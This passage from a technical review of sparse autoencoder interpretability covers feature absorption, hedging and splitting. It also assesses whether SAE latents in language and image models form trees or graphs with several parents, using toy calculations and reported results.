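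The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which understates the child latent's activation. With decoders of length 1, the fully absorbed child latent has to fire at √2, and the average sum is 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.58, which is still less than 0.7. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to features of any strength. Two perpendicular parts with strengths a and b add a + b to the sum if separate latents represent them, but only √(a² + b²) if one latent represents both.

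TopK SAEs let a fixed number of latents fire on each token instead of using a sparsity penalty. Partial absorption has no benefit under this rule because both latents still fire, but full absorption stops one from firing, so another latent can fire in its place and reduce the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a simulation of a closely related design, so replacing the penalty with a limit does not remove the incentive for absorption.

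The incentive for absorption depends on how the features occur together. In another of their simulations, an SAE recovered four perpendicular features perfectly when they fired independently. Absorption appeared when one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent). It still appeared, but more weakly, when the child fired with its parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, so absorption does not prove that two features are strictly nested.

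### Opposite effects on activations and directions

Suppose that a model has two families of this kind: "mathematics" with the children "algebra" and "geometry", and "animals" with the children "dogs" and "cats". All six directions are perpendicular, and siblings never occur on the same token. With decoders scaled to length 1, the two dictionaries give these results:

| Measurement | Faithful dictionary | Fully absorbed dictionary |
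|---|---|---|
| Share of the child's tokens on which the parent fires | 1 | 0 |
| Result of the pair test for parent and child | Nested | Disjoint |
| Cosine of parent and child decoders | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cosine of sibling decoders | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sums of squared decoder distances for the four children | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Shape of the four child decoders | Star | Tree |

The faithful dictionary passes the nesting test, but its decoder directions form a star tree. In the absorbed dictionary, the children's decoder directions form a perfect tree with an inner branch of length 1, but no parent fires at the same time as its child. "Mathematics", "algebra" and "geometry" would look like three sibling topics if we used only their activations.

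The tree built from the absorbed dictionary's decoder distances groups the concepts correctly. Absorption adds the parent's direction to each child, which the faithful child latents leave out, so this flaw in the dictionary improves the result of the decoder test. A researcher who used only decoder distances would rate the absorbed dictionary as more hierarchical than the faithful one, while a researcher who used only activations would rate it as less hierarchical, even though both dictionaries describe the same model.

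The toy model probably exaggerates the effect of absorption on directions. Chanin and colleagues report that absorbing latents in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the direction of the absorbed first letter. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.12 with that direction and share nothing else, their cosine with each other is about 0.014, which is less than the 0.021 typical of random directions. The estimated letter direction is imperfect, since even the main latent for S has a cosine of only about 0.6 with it. Correcting for this raises the cosine between the two absorbing latents to about 0.04, still far below 0.5. For spelling, absorption can therefore destroy the nesting of activations without producing a visible tree of directions.

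### Partial absorption and false parents

Absorption is often incomplete. In one simulation, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the parent feature. When the child feature was present, the parent latent fired at 0.22 if the parent feature's strength was 1.00, at 0.12 if it was 0.90, and not at all if it was 0.75. The child latent contributes a fixed amount of the parent's direction, so the parent latent fires only when the parent feature is stronger than that amount.

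*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful picture of this. In an SAE that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU SAE), each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. In the simulation, the parent latent's boundary cuts through the child's tokens, so the parent does not fire on the weaker ones.

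This is enough to make nested features conflict. Suppose the cut-off is at a strength of 0.8 and the parent's strength is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, so the parent latent does not fire on 30% of the child's tokens. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the parent latent might fire alone on 300, both latents on 140, and the child latent alone on 60. The parent latent then covers only 140 of the child's 200 tokens, a coverage of 0.7, and the pair fails the test even though the child feature occurs only where the parent feature does.

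A false conflict can also produce a false second parent. For example, suppose "quadratic" falls under "algebra", which falls under "mathematics". The "algebra" latent fires on 100 tokens, and the "quadratic" latent fires on 20 of them. The "mathematics" latent fires on all 20 quadratic tokens, because they are strongly mathematical, but on only 50 of the other 80, so it covers 70% of "algebra". At a coverage threshold of 0.9, "quadratic" has two parents, and neither parent falls under the other. The number of surplus parents is 2 edges − 3 nodes + 2 roots = 1, whereas the true chain has 0.

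So far, this false reticulation is only a deduction from the toy model. To test it, a researcher could generate artificial activations from features arranged in a tree, vary the strengths of the features, and train SAEs at several sparsities. If the deduction is right, extra parents will appear after training even though the original tree had none. They should be concentrated on tokens where the parent feature is present but its latent does not fire.

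Evidence from a trained model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found 7,067 latents that absorbed a first letter on at least three words. None of these latents was contained in the letter's main latent, even under a lenient rule that required the main latent to cover only 70% of their tokens. In 99.99% of cases, neither latent contained the other.

That agrees with the prediction, but Zhang and colleagues explain it differently. In one dictionary, the main latent for S missed 682 test words that begin with S, and a single other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent fires on "stasis" and "stereotyp", but also on "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. It apparently represents the letters "st" anywhere in a word, which overlaps with "starts with S" but is not a subtype of it.

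In the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of a typical absorbing latent's tokens don't start with the letter. Many of these latents would therefore fail to nest inside the main latent even if the main latent fired on every word that starts with the letter. The 99.99% figure also combines disjoint pairs with conflicting ones, though the deduction treats them differently. A sharper test would keep only absorbing latents whose tokens all start with the letter and count how many conflict with the main latent.

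### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues introduced the standard measurement of absorption, which uses a spelling task. The prompt gives examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ends with a new word, whose first letter the model must supply. They train a linear probe to read that letter from the model's activation at the new word, then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fires.

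Such a word counts as absorbed if removing one other latent reduces the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any of the rest, and if that latent's direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

A latent with a small cosine with the probe can still matter if it fires strongly. The latent for the word "short" has about a fifth of the main S latent's cosine with the probe but fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from this latent, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the spelling.

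"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, at a rate that rose with width and sparsity. Its measure of absorption is conservative, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved information about a word's first letter to the end of the prompt.

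Zhang and colleagues used a variant that works without removing latents, and Jin and colleagues used a standard benchmark. Both studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Absorption rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, about 65,000 latents | 20–40 | 22–32% | Zhang and colleagues |
| TopK, about 4,000 to 65,000 latents | 160 or more | At most 2.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
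| ReLU, about 4,000 to 65,000 latents | 18–694 | At most 7.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Batch TopK, about 65,000 latents | 100 | 19.1% | Jin and colleagues |

(Batch TopK SAEs limit the number of active latents over a whole batch of tokens instead of on each token.)

The rate also varies between models. For Batch TopK SAEs at layer 20, Jin and colleagues measured 14.7% on Llama 3 8B and 0.7% on Qwen3 8B, so a correction estimated on one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

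A low absorption rate doesn't always mean the latents are reliable. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, the main latents fired on as little as 9% of a letter's words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these dictionaries have no latent for the letter at all, so there is nothing for other latents to absorb. Low coverage alone is also poor evidence of absorption. Across all their SAEs, absorption explained only 19% of the words that the best-covering latent for a letter missed, and many of the others were foreign words whose first letter the model represents weakly.

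The most important finding for a test of hierarchy is that the same parent and child can pass or fail depending on sparsity. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the average probability that the parent fires when the child fires was 0.41 with 40 active latents per token, 0.91 with 160, and 0.99 with 640. At a threshold of 0.9, only the two denser SAEs would pass.

However, the densest SAE passes trivially, because a latent that fires almost everywhere covers almost any child. When its main latent for a letter fires, the token starts with that letter only 16% of the time, and the latent fires on at least half the words for each of about nine letters. Very sparse and very dense dictionaries are both risky choices for the nesting test.

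### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption requires a separate latent for the child, which a narrow dictionary may not have. Without one, correlated features distort the dictionary in a different way, known as feature hedging. Suvorikova and colleagues cite work by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) on this effect.

Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the parent and child in the toy model. If its direction is w₁, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but loses the child's part on 20% of tokens, which gives an average squared error of 0.2. Ignoring the sparsity penalty and the SAE's offsets, the best direction is (2w₁ + w₂)/√5, which halves the error to 0.1. The parent latent then contains part of the child because the two occur together.

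Hedging can make a comparison between dictionary widths misleading. The hedged latent has a cosine of 0.89 with the parent latent in a wider, faithful dictionary and 0.45 with the child latent. The second value would look like evidence that the child latent refines the hedged one, even though the model's parent and child directions are perpendicular.

The match is worse if the wider dictionary has absorbed the parent. The hedged latent has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the parent latent but 0.95 with the absorbed child latent, so a nearest-neighbour rule would match this broad latent to the specific child latent. Comparing which tokens the latents fire on only partly avoids this mistake, because the hedged latent fires on all the parent's tokens and no single latent in the wider dictionary does.

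Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy, because any two features that often occur together can partly merge if the dictionary is too narrow to separate them. A tree built from the decoder directions of a narrow dictionary may therefore show which topics occur together in the text.

### Splitting as evidence of a hierarchy

Feature splitting is the most familiar reason for calling SAE features hierarchical. Chanin and colleagues, who credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) with first describing it, give an example from Gemma 2 2B in which one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". Together, the two latents identify words that begin with the letter much better than either does alone.

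The example fits a tree if "starts with L" is the only parent considered. But case applies to every letter, so "starts with a capital L" also belongs under "starts with a capital". With several letters, the latents form a grid of letter by case. A split shows that a broad concept has parts, but whether they form a tree depends on how they relate to the parts of other concepts.

A split need not correspond to any real division. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised split in which several latents share the broad latent's decoder direction and divide its tokens among them. The reconstruction and the sparsity penalty are the same for any division of the tokens, whether it separates algebra from geometry or is arbitrary.

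If two pieces hold 64% and 36% of the broad latent's energy (its average squared activation), their activation similarities with it are the square roots of these shares, 0.8 and 0.6. These values depend only on the sizes of the pieces, so even a meaningless division would look like strong evidence of refinement.

In practice, the encoder restricts which divisions are possible, and a wider dictionary may benefit from useful ones. But a wider dictionary can also split a cluster simply because it has more latents, as in the earlier demonstration with two round clusters. The extra latents can reduce the loss by describing variation within a cluster, whether or not that variation corresponds to a concept in the model.

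The latents produced by a real split also overlap and miss some of the broad latent's tokens, and their number depends on a training setting. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens on which a letter's latent fired in a dictionary of about 4,000 latents. In a dictionary of about 65,000, they then counted the latents for which at least half of the tokens they fired on were in this group. The median number of these fragments per letter was 579 with 40 active latents per token and 1,922 with 160. In both cases, the fragments covered only about three quarters of the original group, and about two fired on each covered token.

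Decomposing latents gives further evidence against a single tree. Leask and colleagues (2025) matched latents across SAEs of different widths and concluded that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units. A related method, the meta-SAE, trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE's latents, called meta-latents, are the parts that make up the original latents. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for "Einstein" decomposes into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

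Each of these parts is broader than "Einstein", and none contains the others, so the latent has several parents. Absorption may explain why the latent's decoder direction includes these parts. If the "Einstein" latent replaces three general latents, its direction has to include all three of theirs.

Absorption can expose a grid as easily as a tree. Suppose that latents for Einstein, Beethoven, Feynman and Gershwin each absorb a nationality and a profession, and that each also has a part of its own. Einstein and Beethoven share "German", and Einstein and Feynman share "physicist". Before scaling, the squared distance is 4 between people who share one attribute and 6 between those who share none. The three ways of splitting the four people into pairs give sums of 8, 8 and 12, so the quartet score is 1. In a faithful dictionary, these latents would contain only their individual parts and would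 form a star.

Meta-latents also need a baseline, because a meta-SAE is trained to use few active latents, just as an ordinary SAE is, and it returns some decomposition for any set of directions. A researcher should run it on random directions with the same covariance as the real ones, and check that the meta-latents predict where the general latents should have fired.

Retraining with another seed helps to identify arbitrary splits, because they tend to change between runs. If many divisions give nearly the same loss, the random starting point can determine which one training produces. This may be one reason why Paulo and Belrose found so few matching latents.

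But a division that recurs in every training run could still be an artefact. Over five runs with different seeds, Jin and colleagues measured an average absorption rate of 19.1% for Batch TopK SAEs, with a 95% confidence interval of only ±2.4 percentage points. The sparsity penalty pushes every run in the same direction, so changing the sparsity can reveal absorption, but retraining with the same settings cannot.

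Suvorikova and colleagues also show how splitting and absorption differ when latents are traced from one dictionary to another. In the toy model, 40% of the faithful parent latent's energy comes from tokens that also have the child. When their method moves the energy to the absorbed dictionary at the lowest transport cost, 60% of the parent's energy goes to the new parent latent and 40% to the absorbing one. Splitting a broad latent in two could give the same percentages, but in absorption all of the faithful child latent's energy also goes to the absorbing latent, which therefore receives equal amounts from the faithful parent and child. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same energy, so the pattern will be less clear.

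### Training methods that reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption by requiring their small inner dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent. On a token with both the parent and child features, the squared error is 2 if the parent latent is absorbed and doesn't fire, and 1 if it fires. Averaged over all tokens, absorption raises the inner dictionary's error from 0.2 to 0.4, which can outweigh the gain in sparsity.

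In a comparison by Jin and colleagues at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka design reduced the absorption rate from 19.1% to 3.6% but reconstructed the model's output slightly less accurately. The inner dictionary is also narrow, so the toy model predicts hedging, in which the parent latent turns partly towards the child because this reduces the inner error further, from 0.2 to 0.1. A Matryoshka SAE may therefore have fewer missing activations but more latents whose directions mix parent and child features.

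Jin and colleagues propose a different remedy, a penalty that compares latents across a batch of tokens. For each latent and its nearest neighbour by decoder direction, they take the square root of each latent's summed squared activations and add the two results. For ten tokens in the proportions of the toy model, the faithful dictionary scores √5 + √2 = 3.65 and the fully absorbed one √3 + √4 = 3.73. Minimising this sum alone would favour an intermediate state, since it falls to 3.45 at δ = 0.45. The penalty avoids this by multiplying the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, which is 0 for the faithful dictionary.

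This method reduced absorption to 6.6%. OrtSAE, an earlier design that pushes decoder directions apart, reached 8.2%. Both methods directly affect the test for a tree because they penalise similar sibling directions. Jin and colleagues' method lowered the average cosine between a latent and its closest neighbour from 0.33 to 0.10. Decoder distances in such a dictionary will look more like those of a star tree whatever concepts the model has, so the nesting test is the better choice there.

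Matching-pursuit SAEs, which Zhang and colleagues list among the newer designs, choose latents one at a time. They select the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left. This suits a hierarchy in which a general latent explains most of an activation and a specific one explains the rest.

The toy model suggests that this procedure does not prevent absorption by itself. Given the activation w₁ + w₂ and the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent has a match of 1 and the absorbing latent a match of 1.41. The procedure therefore selects the absorbing latent first, and no part of the activation remains for the parent latent to reconstruct. The toy model does not show whether a trained SAE would learn that dictionary, so its absorption rate needs to be measured like any other SAE's.

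### Checks for splitting and absorption

A supervised probe can detect the parent concept without relying on the parent latent. The researcher trains the probe on labelled examples, then measures how often it detects the parent concept on tokens where the child latent fires. In the fully absorbed dictionary, the parent latent's coverage of these tokens is 0, but an accurate probe's coverage is 1. A large gap between the two indicates that the SAE has lost the nesting. Probes need labels, and they can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

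Where probes are impractical, labels and activations may be enough to estimate absorption. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of words starting with a given letter on which a more specific latent fired but no main latent did. Across their TopK SAEs, this share correlated at 0.975 with the absorption rate they measured with a probe.

TopK SAEs allow another check because they keep only the largest latent values for each token, so a latent can have a positive value and still be discarded. With 20 active latents per token, the parent's value was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where a child latent fired but the parent did not, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. Recalculating coverage from the values before this cutoff could therefore recover some of the missing nesting, although random latents need the same treatment for comparison.

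The toy model also predicts that, under absorption, the parent's encoder points away from the child and the child's decoder points towards the parent. But Zhang and colleagues found that parent and child encoders were nearly perpendicular in trained SAEs. In a TopK SAE, stronger latents can displace the parent even if its encoder doesn't point away from the child, so nearly perpendicular encoders there are not evidence against absorption.

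A random subset of the parent is also a useful control for each child. For two-letter prefixes such as "st", Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest latent that covered the prefix and the smallest that covered its first letter. In 27% of cases, neither latent contained the other. When they replaced the words sharing the prefix with an equal number of random words starting with the same letter, this happened in only 1.4% of cases, so small groups and noisy activations explain few of the failures.

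The researcher should repeat these measurements at several widths and sparsities, and report how selective each parent latent is alongside its coverage. A relation that holds over a range of settings, with a selective parent throughout, is much better evidence than one from a single SAE. Comparing activations with decoder distances then narrows down the explanation:

| Activations of parent and child | Decoder directions of the children | Likely explanation | Next check |
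|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Star | Hierarchy with separate latents for the added parts | Build the tree from each concept's average activation |
| Disjoint | Tree | Full absorption, or related topics without a common parent | Use a probe to find out whether the parent is present on the child's tokens |
| Conflicting | Tree | Partial absorption, or concepts that overlap | Read the child's tokens that fall outside the parent concept |
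| Disjoint | Star | No hierarchy, or absorption too weak to show in the directions | Repeat with more active latents per token |
| Nested only in the densest dictionaries | Either | A parent latent that fires almost everywhere | Measure how many of its tokens belong to the parent concept |

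## What trained models have shown so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied quartet scores, neighbour joining or split networks to SAE latents. The evidence on whether latents form a tree is therefore indirect. It comes from graphs that record each latent's parents, from SAEs whose training imposes a tree, and from a large survey of how tree-like a model's raw activations are.

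### Parents per latent in image models

Grandien and colleagues built such graphs for six kinds of SAE:

- an ordinary TopK SAE
- ArchMSAE, a Matryoshka SAE that nests dictionaries of different widths
- ActMSAE, a Matryoshka SAE that nests different numbers of active latents
- EWG-SAE, which gives separate groups of latents different sparsity penalties
- a matching-pursuit SAE
- H-SAE, the two-level design by Muchane and colleagues

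They trained each kind of dictionary on image activations from three models. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and Gemma 4 E2B is a Google model that accepts both images and text. Each dictionary had about 6,100 latents.

For every design except H-SAE, which has its own tree, they drew an arrow from one latent to another if the first covered at least 90% of the second's activation. They then removed redundant arrows and fragments whose root had fewer than five descendants.

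Most of the resulting hierarchies have only two levels. On CLIP, the TopK graph contains about a third of the dictionary, with 161 roots, 1,880 latents on the second level and only 80 below that. ActMSAE is the exception, with 1,147 of its 3,341 latents on the third level or lower. The matching-pursuit SAE produced no graph on CLIP, probably because choosing latents one at a time stops similar ones from firing together.

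Grandien and colleagues do not report the average number of parents per latent, but it can be calculated from their counts. The TopK graph on CLIP has 3,011 edges and 2,120 nodes, of which 161 are roots. The other 1,959 latents therefore have an average of 3,011/1,959 = 1.54 parents each, with 3,011 − 1,959 = 1,052 surplus parents, meaning parents beyond a latent's first. ActMSAE, with 6,170 edges, 3,341 nodes and 371 roots, has an average of 2.08 parents per non-root latent and 3,200 surplus parents. In a set of separate trees, the average would be 1 and the surplus would be 0.

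The other graphs give similar results. All of these figures are calculated here from averages over three training runs:

| SAE | Parents per non-root latent, CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.70 |
| ArchMSAE | 1.81 | 1.43 | 2.32 |
| ActMSAE | 2.08 | 1.79 | 2.32 |
| EWG-SAE | 3.16 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| H-SAE | 1 (by design) | 1 (by design) | 1 (by design) |

The average number of parents per latent doesn't show how many latents have more than one. In the TopK graph on CLIP, at most 1,052 of 1,959 latents (54%) do, and the number is lower if some have three or more. In the ActMSAE graph, parents beyond each latent's first outnumber the non-root latents, so some latents must have at least three parents.

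### How far to trust the count

Near-duplicate latents can inflate the count. Grandien and colleagues measured duplication among siblings with the Jaccard index, the number of inputs on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. On CLIP, about 1,700 ActMSAE latents have a sibling with an index above 0.5.

If two latents fire equally often, each covers two thirds of the other at an index of 0.5 and 90% at an index of 0.82. Two latents with an index between these values are too different for the graph to link them directly, but a child that fires where they overlap will have both as parents.

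The roots in ActMSAE are distinct, with an average index of only 0.07 between each root and the root most similar to it, but this average rises to 0.49 on the second level. ActMSAE has 1,372 parents but only 371 roots, so most of its parents are on lower levels, where near-duplicates are common, and its figure of 2.08 is probably too high. This objection is weaker for the TopK SAE, whose siblings have an average index of 0.02, compared with 0.32 for ActMSAE.

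A few very broad latents could also produce many of the surplus parents. The filter for such latents removes only those with about 307 or more children, so a latent with 300 remains. Four latents of that size, each a second parent to 300 others, could account for all 1,052 surplus parents in the TopK graph. On Gemma 4, only 25 TopK latents are parents, and they have an average of 58 children each.

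The threshold could bias the number of parents per latent in either direction. The graph omits a true second parent if it covers only 89% of a child, which lowers the count. Partial absorption can raise the count by breaking the link between "mathematics" and "algebra" and leaving "quadratic" with both as direct parents. Grandien and colleagues found that varying the threshold made little difference to how the SAE designs compare, but that doesn't establish how the number of parents per latent would change.

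Evidence from a language model suggests that many parents chosen one at a time are unreliable. When Shen and colleagues selected each parent separately, 35% of the relations with several parents still predicted the child reliably on new data, compared with 66% when they evaluated each set of parents as a whole in the same dictionary. The method used to build the graphs of image latents also adds parents one at a time, based on coverage alone.

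CLIP and DINOv2 represent a whole image with one vector, so a "surfboard" latent may nearly always fire with a "sea" latent because the two objects appear in the same photographs. "Sea" would then count as a parent of "surfboard", although a surfboard is not a kind of sea. The Gemma 4 SAEs use 280 separate patches of each image, yet their TopK latents have slightly more parents. Whole-image vectors therefore probably don't explain all of the surplus, though each patch's activation may already include information about the rest of the image.

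Some parent features group concepts by wording more than by content. One ActMSAE hierarchy on CLIP puts swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP learned from captions, so a shared English word was apparently enough to connect them.

The most useful missing control is a planted tree, which would show how many surplus parents the same SAEs and rules produce when the true structure has none. Without it, the TopK figure of 1.54 is good evidence that these graphs are not trees, but only weak evidence of what share of concepts have two parents.

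### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues identify soft absorption, a milder form of absorption in which the parent latent still fires with its child, but its activation weakens as the child's grows.

A variation on the earlier toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the parent feature always has a strength of 1, and the child latent's direction includes half a unit of the parent's direction for each unit of its own activation. The parent latent then only has to supply the rest:

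| Child latent's activation | Parent's direction supplied by the child | Parent latent's activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The parent fires on all three tokens, so its coverage is 1 and the pair passes the nesting test. But the two features' activations have a rank correlation of −1. If a researcher raised the firing threshold to 0.3 to remove weak activations, the parent would no longer count as firing on the token where the child is strongest.

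Grandien and colleagues use two measures to detect this. One is how often the parent's activation is at least as strong as the child's when both fire. The other is the rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child on inputs where at least one child fires. The ordinary TopK SAE scores low on both, even though the 90% threshold has already excluded most pairs with ordinary absorption. The average correlation is positive for every design, but each also has many parents with a negative correlation.

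Neither measure is conclusive for a single pair. An image may show an egg clearly without showing whether it is a chicken's egg, so a strong "egg" latent and a weak "chicken" latent can both be accurate. Grandien and colleagues therefore expect parents to be stronger on average but not on every input.

Soft absorption matters most for distances that use activation strength. It can lower the activation similarity of a perfectly nested parent and child, so a poor fit to a tree could again come from the SAE rather than the concepts.

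### Low cophenetic correlations

Grandien and colleagues also report a version of the cophenetic correlation, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a phylogenetic test. They took the latents without children and compared two quantities for every pair. One is the similarity of the images that activate the two latents most strongly, and the other is the depth of their lowest common ancestor in the graph. On CLIP, the correlations are:

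| SAE | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|
| EWG-SAE | 0.022 |
| H-SAE | 0.077 |
| TopK | 0.187 |
| ArchMSAE | 0.220 |
| ActMSAE | 0.252 |

These correlations are not comparable with the much higher 0.993 for the neighbour-joining tree that omitted one parent of "deceptive flattery", because these graphs come from co-firing and were not fitted to the image similarities.

The shallow graphs also keep the correlation low. In a two-level hierarchy, a pair of latents either shares a parent or does not, and most pairs do not. If 3% of pairs shared a parent and were on average one standard deviation more similar than the rest, the correlation would be only √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.17, about the same as for the TopK SAE. The correlation can therefore be low even when siblings clearly resemble one another. The result for EWG-SAE is more informative, because its siblings are barely more similar than random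 pairs.

### SAEs with a tree built in

Three groups have trained language model SAEs whose design includes a tree. Two of the methods are *Tree SAE* and H-SAE. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third, HSAE, which is a different method from H-SAE. HSAE trains four dictionaries of increasing width together and assigns most latents in each wider dictionary to one parent in the next narrower one.

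| Design | Language model | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tree SAE* | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | TopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs | More pairs meet both the coverage and reconstruction conditions |
| HSAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Separate SAEs linked into a tree after training | Average coverage of a child by its parent is 0.77, up from 0.66 |
| H-SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | TopK SAE without a tree | Better reconstruction and less absorption |

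*Tree SAE* sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary and checked whether their children met both conditions. Its own design had a clear advantage, but at least part of that comes from the training loss, which requires each level of the tree to reconstruct the activation using only that level and the levels above it.

Let p be the cosine between the parent's direction and the true direction of the child's concept, and let c be the same cosine for the child's own direction. If the two latents' directions are perpendicular and their activations are the best possible, the losses for one parent and one child are:

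Ordinary loss: 1 − p² − c²

Tree loss: 2 − 2p² − c²

With p = 0 and c = 1, the parent contributes nothing to the child's concept. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.8, both latents contribute to it. The ordinary loss is 0 in both cases, but the tree loss falls from 1 to 0.64. Training therefore directly rewards parents that meet the reconstruction condition, so a high pass rate shows that the method works as intended but is weak evidence of how GPT-2 organises its concepts.

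HSAE parents are inactive on an average of 23% of the tokens where their children fire, even though training encourages the two to match. Coverage is 0.80 at layer 20 of the same model but only 0.35 at layer 18 of Qwen3 4B, where the linked separate SAEs reached 0.31. If individual pairs are close to the average, few would pass a threshold of 0.9. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the remaining mismatches come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

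They also tested how well the children predict their parent, by treating a parent as active whenever at least one child was. The Hamming distance, or number of disagreements, between the predicted and actual activity was 21.3 for HSAE and 36.1 for the separate SAEs. The standard version of HSAE leaves the 20% of latents with the weakest match to a parent out of the tree. The distance rose to 22.8 when each parent could have at most two children, and to 24.0 when every latent had to have a parent. The second increase fits the idea that some latents don't belong in a tree, but leaving out the hardest cases would improve the average anyway.

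HSAE's training would also affect a test based on decoder directions. It penalises the difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's. When only one child fires, the penalty is lowest if that child points in the same direction as its parent, so siblings tend to become similar and decoder distances should look tree-like. In *Tree SAE*, parents and children are nearly perpendicular, so the children may look like a star instead. Two designs with a built-in tree could therefore give opposite results in the same test.

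A tree built from activation patterns would probably show the siblings in both designs as a star. In *Tree SAE*, latents with the same parent fire together less than 3% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that siblings fire together no more often than latents in ordinary SAEs do, although the activations that trigger the siblings lie close together.

H-SAE attaches a small dictionary of 16 or 64 child latents to each general latent and lets at most one child fire at a time. Muchane and colleagues tested whether this reduces how often different languages have separate latents for the same thing. They translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. For English and French, an average of 8.4 H-SAE latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. Latents that work across languages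 should cause fewer conflicts between topic and language in a nesting test.

But each general latent in H-SAE comes with 16 or 64 additional latents. The improvement over an ordinary SAE with as many latents as H-SAE has general latents could therefore come from the larger dictionary as well as from the tree.

The same design did less well in the image experiments. Grandien and colleagues estimated how specific a latent is from the similarity of the images that activate it. By this measure, the child is more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs in ImageNet's hierarchy of image categories, but in almost none of the pairs in H-SAE. The cause appears to be poor child latents rather than a reversed hierarchy, because many of the children activate on images with no visible common theme. Training can therefore force latents to activate in a tree even when the concepts they represent do not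 form one.

### Comparing trees with more flexible designs

A built-in tree is evidence about the language model only if it describes new data better than an equally flexible design that is not restricted to a tree. None of the three studies makes that comparison. *Tree SAE* and H-SAE are compared with SAEs that have no explicit relations between latents, and HSAE is compared with another tree and variants of itself.

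Allowing several parents also makes it easier to fit chance patterns. With 50 candidate parents, a latent in a tree has 51 options, counting the option of no parent. If it can have up to three parents, it has 20,876 options. A fair comparison has to use new data or a penalty for the extra choices.

Shen and colleagues come closest with AG-SAE (adaptive graph SAE), which learns from the data whether each latent has no parent, one or several. They compared it with the tree designs on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using the same amount of training data and similar sparsity. Of AG-SAE's 30,718 active latents, 5,421 had one parent and 1,670 had more, so 24% of the latents with parents had several. The latents with parents averaged at least 1.24 each, fewer than in the image graphs, probably because the method rejects parents that add nothing beyond the others.

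They then checked samples of relations from each design. The checks were whether the relation still held on new data, whether the child added information beyond its parents, and whether another language model judged the relation meaningful without knowing which design it came from. The first three columns of results cover only latents with one parent:

| Design | Parents allowed | Holds on new data | Child adds information | Judged meaningful | Passes all three, all relations |
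|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | Any number | 99.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| HSAE | One | 92.9% | 92.1% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary SAE with a graph added later | Any number | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE with a tree added later | One | 48.3% | 54.5% | 24.3% | 22.4% |
| *Tree SAE* | One | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% | 18.8% |

AG-SAE, which doesn't restrict latents to a tree, did better overall than HSAE, which does, but the restriction can't explain most of the difference. AG-SAE also did clearly better among latents with only one parent, where a tree would have been sufficient. Latents in the ordinary SAE could also have any number of parents, yet it did worse overall than HSAE. How the designs were trained and how strictly they selected relations seem to matter more than how many parents they allow.

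AG-SAE gives parents to only 23% of its latents, whereas HSAE gives parents to about 80% of those below its top level. This difference is especially important when comparing their scores, because a method that keeps only its most convincing relations should score higher per relation even if both methods describe the model equally well.

The same problem appears in a test on artificial data. Shen and colleagues planted 24 features, eight each with no parent, one parent and two parents. AG-SAE recovered every set of parents. HSAE recovered 23 of the features but found the correct parent for only two of the eight with one parent. A tree can't represent features with two parents, but that limit doesn't explain why HSAE failed to find the correct parent for the other six.

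The AG-SAE results offer some evidence that a strict tree is inadequate. In the first graph, before it had influenced training, 782 of the 3,125 latents with parents (25%) had more than one. The share was 24% after training, so the graph-guided training apparently did not create this pattern. When the researchers checked a sample of multiple-parent relations on new data, 97% held.

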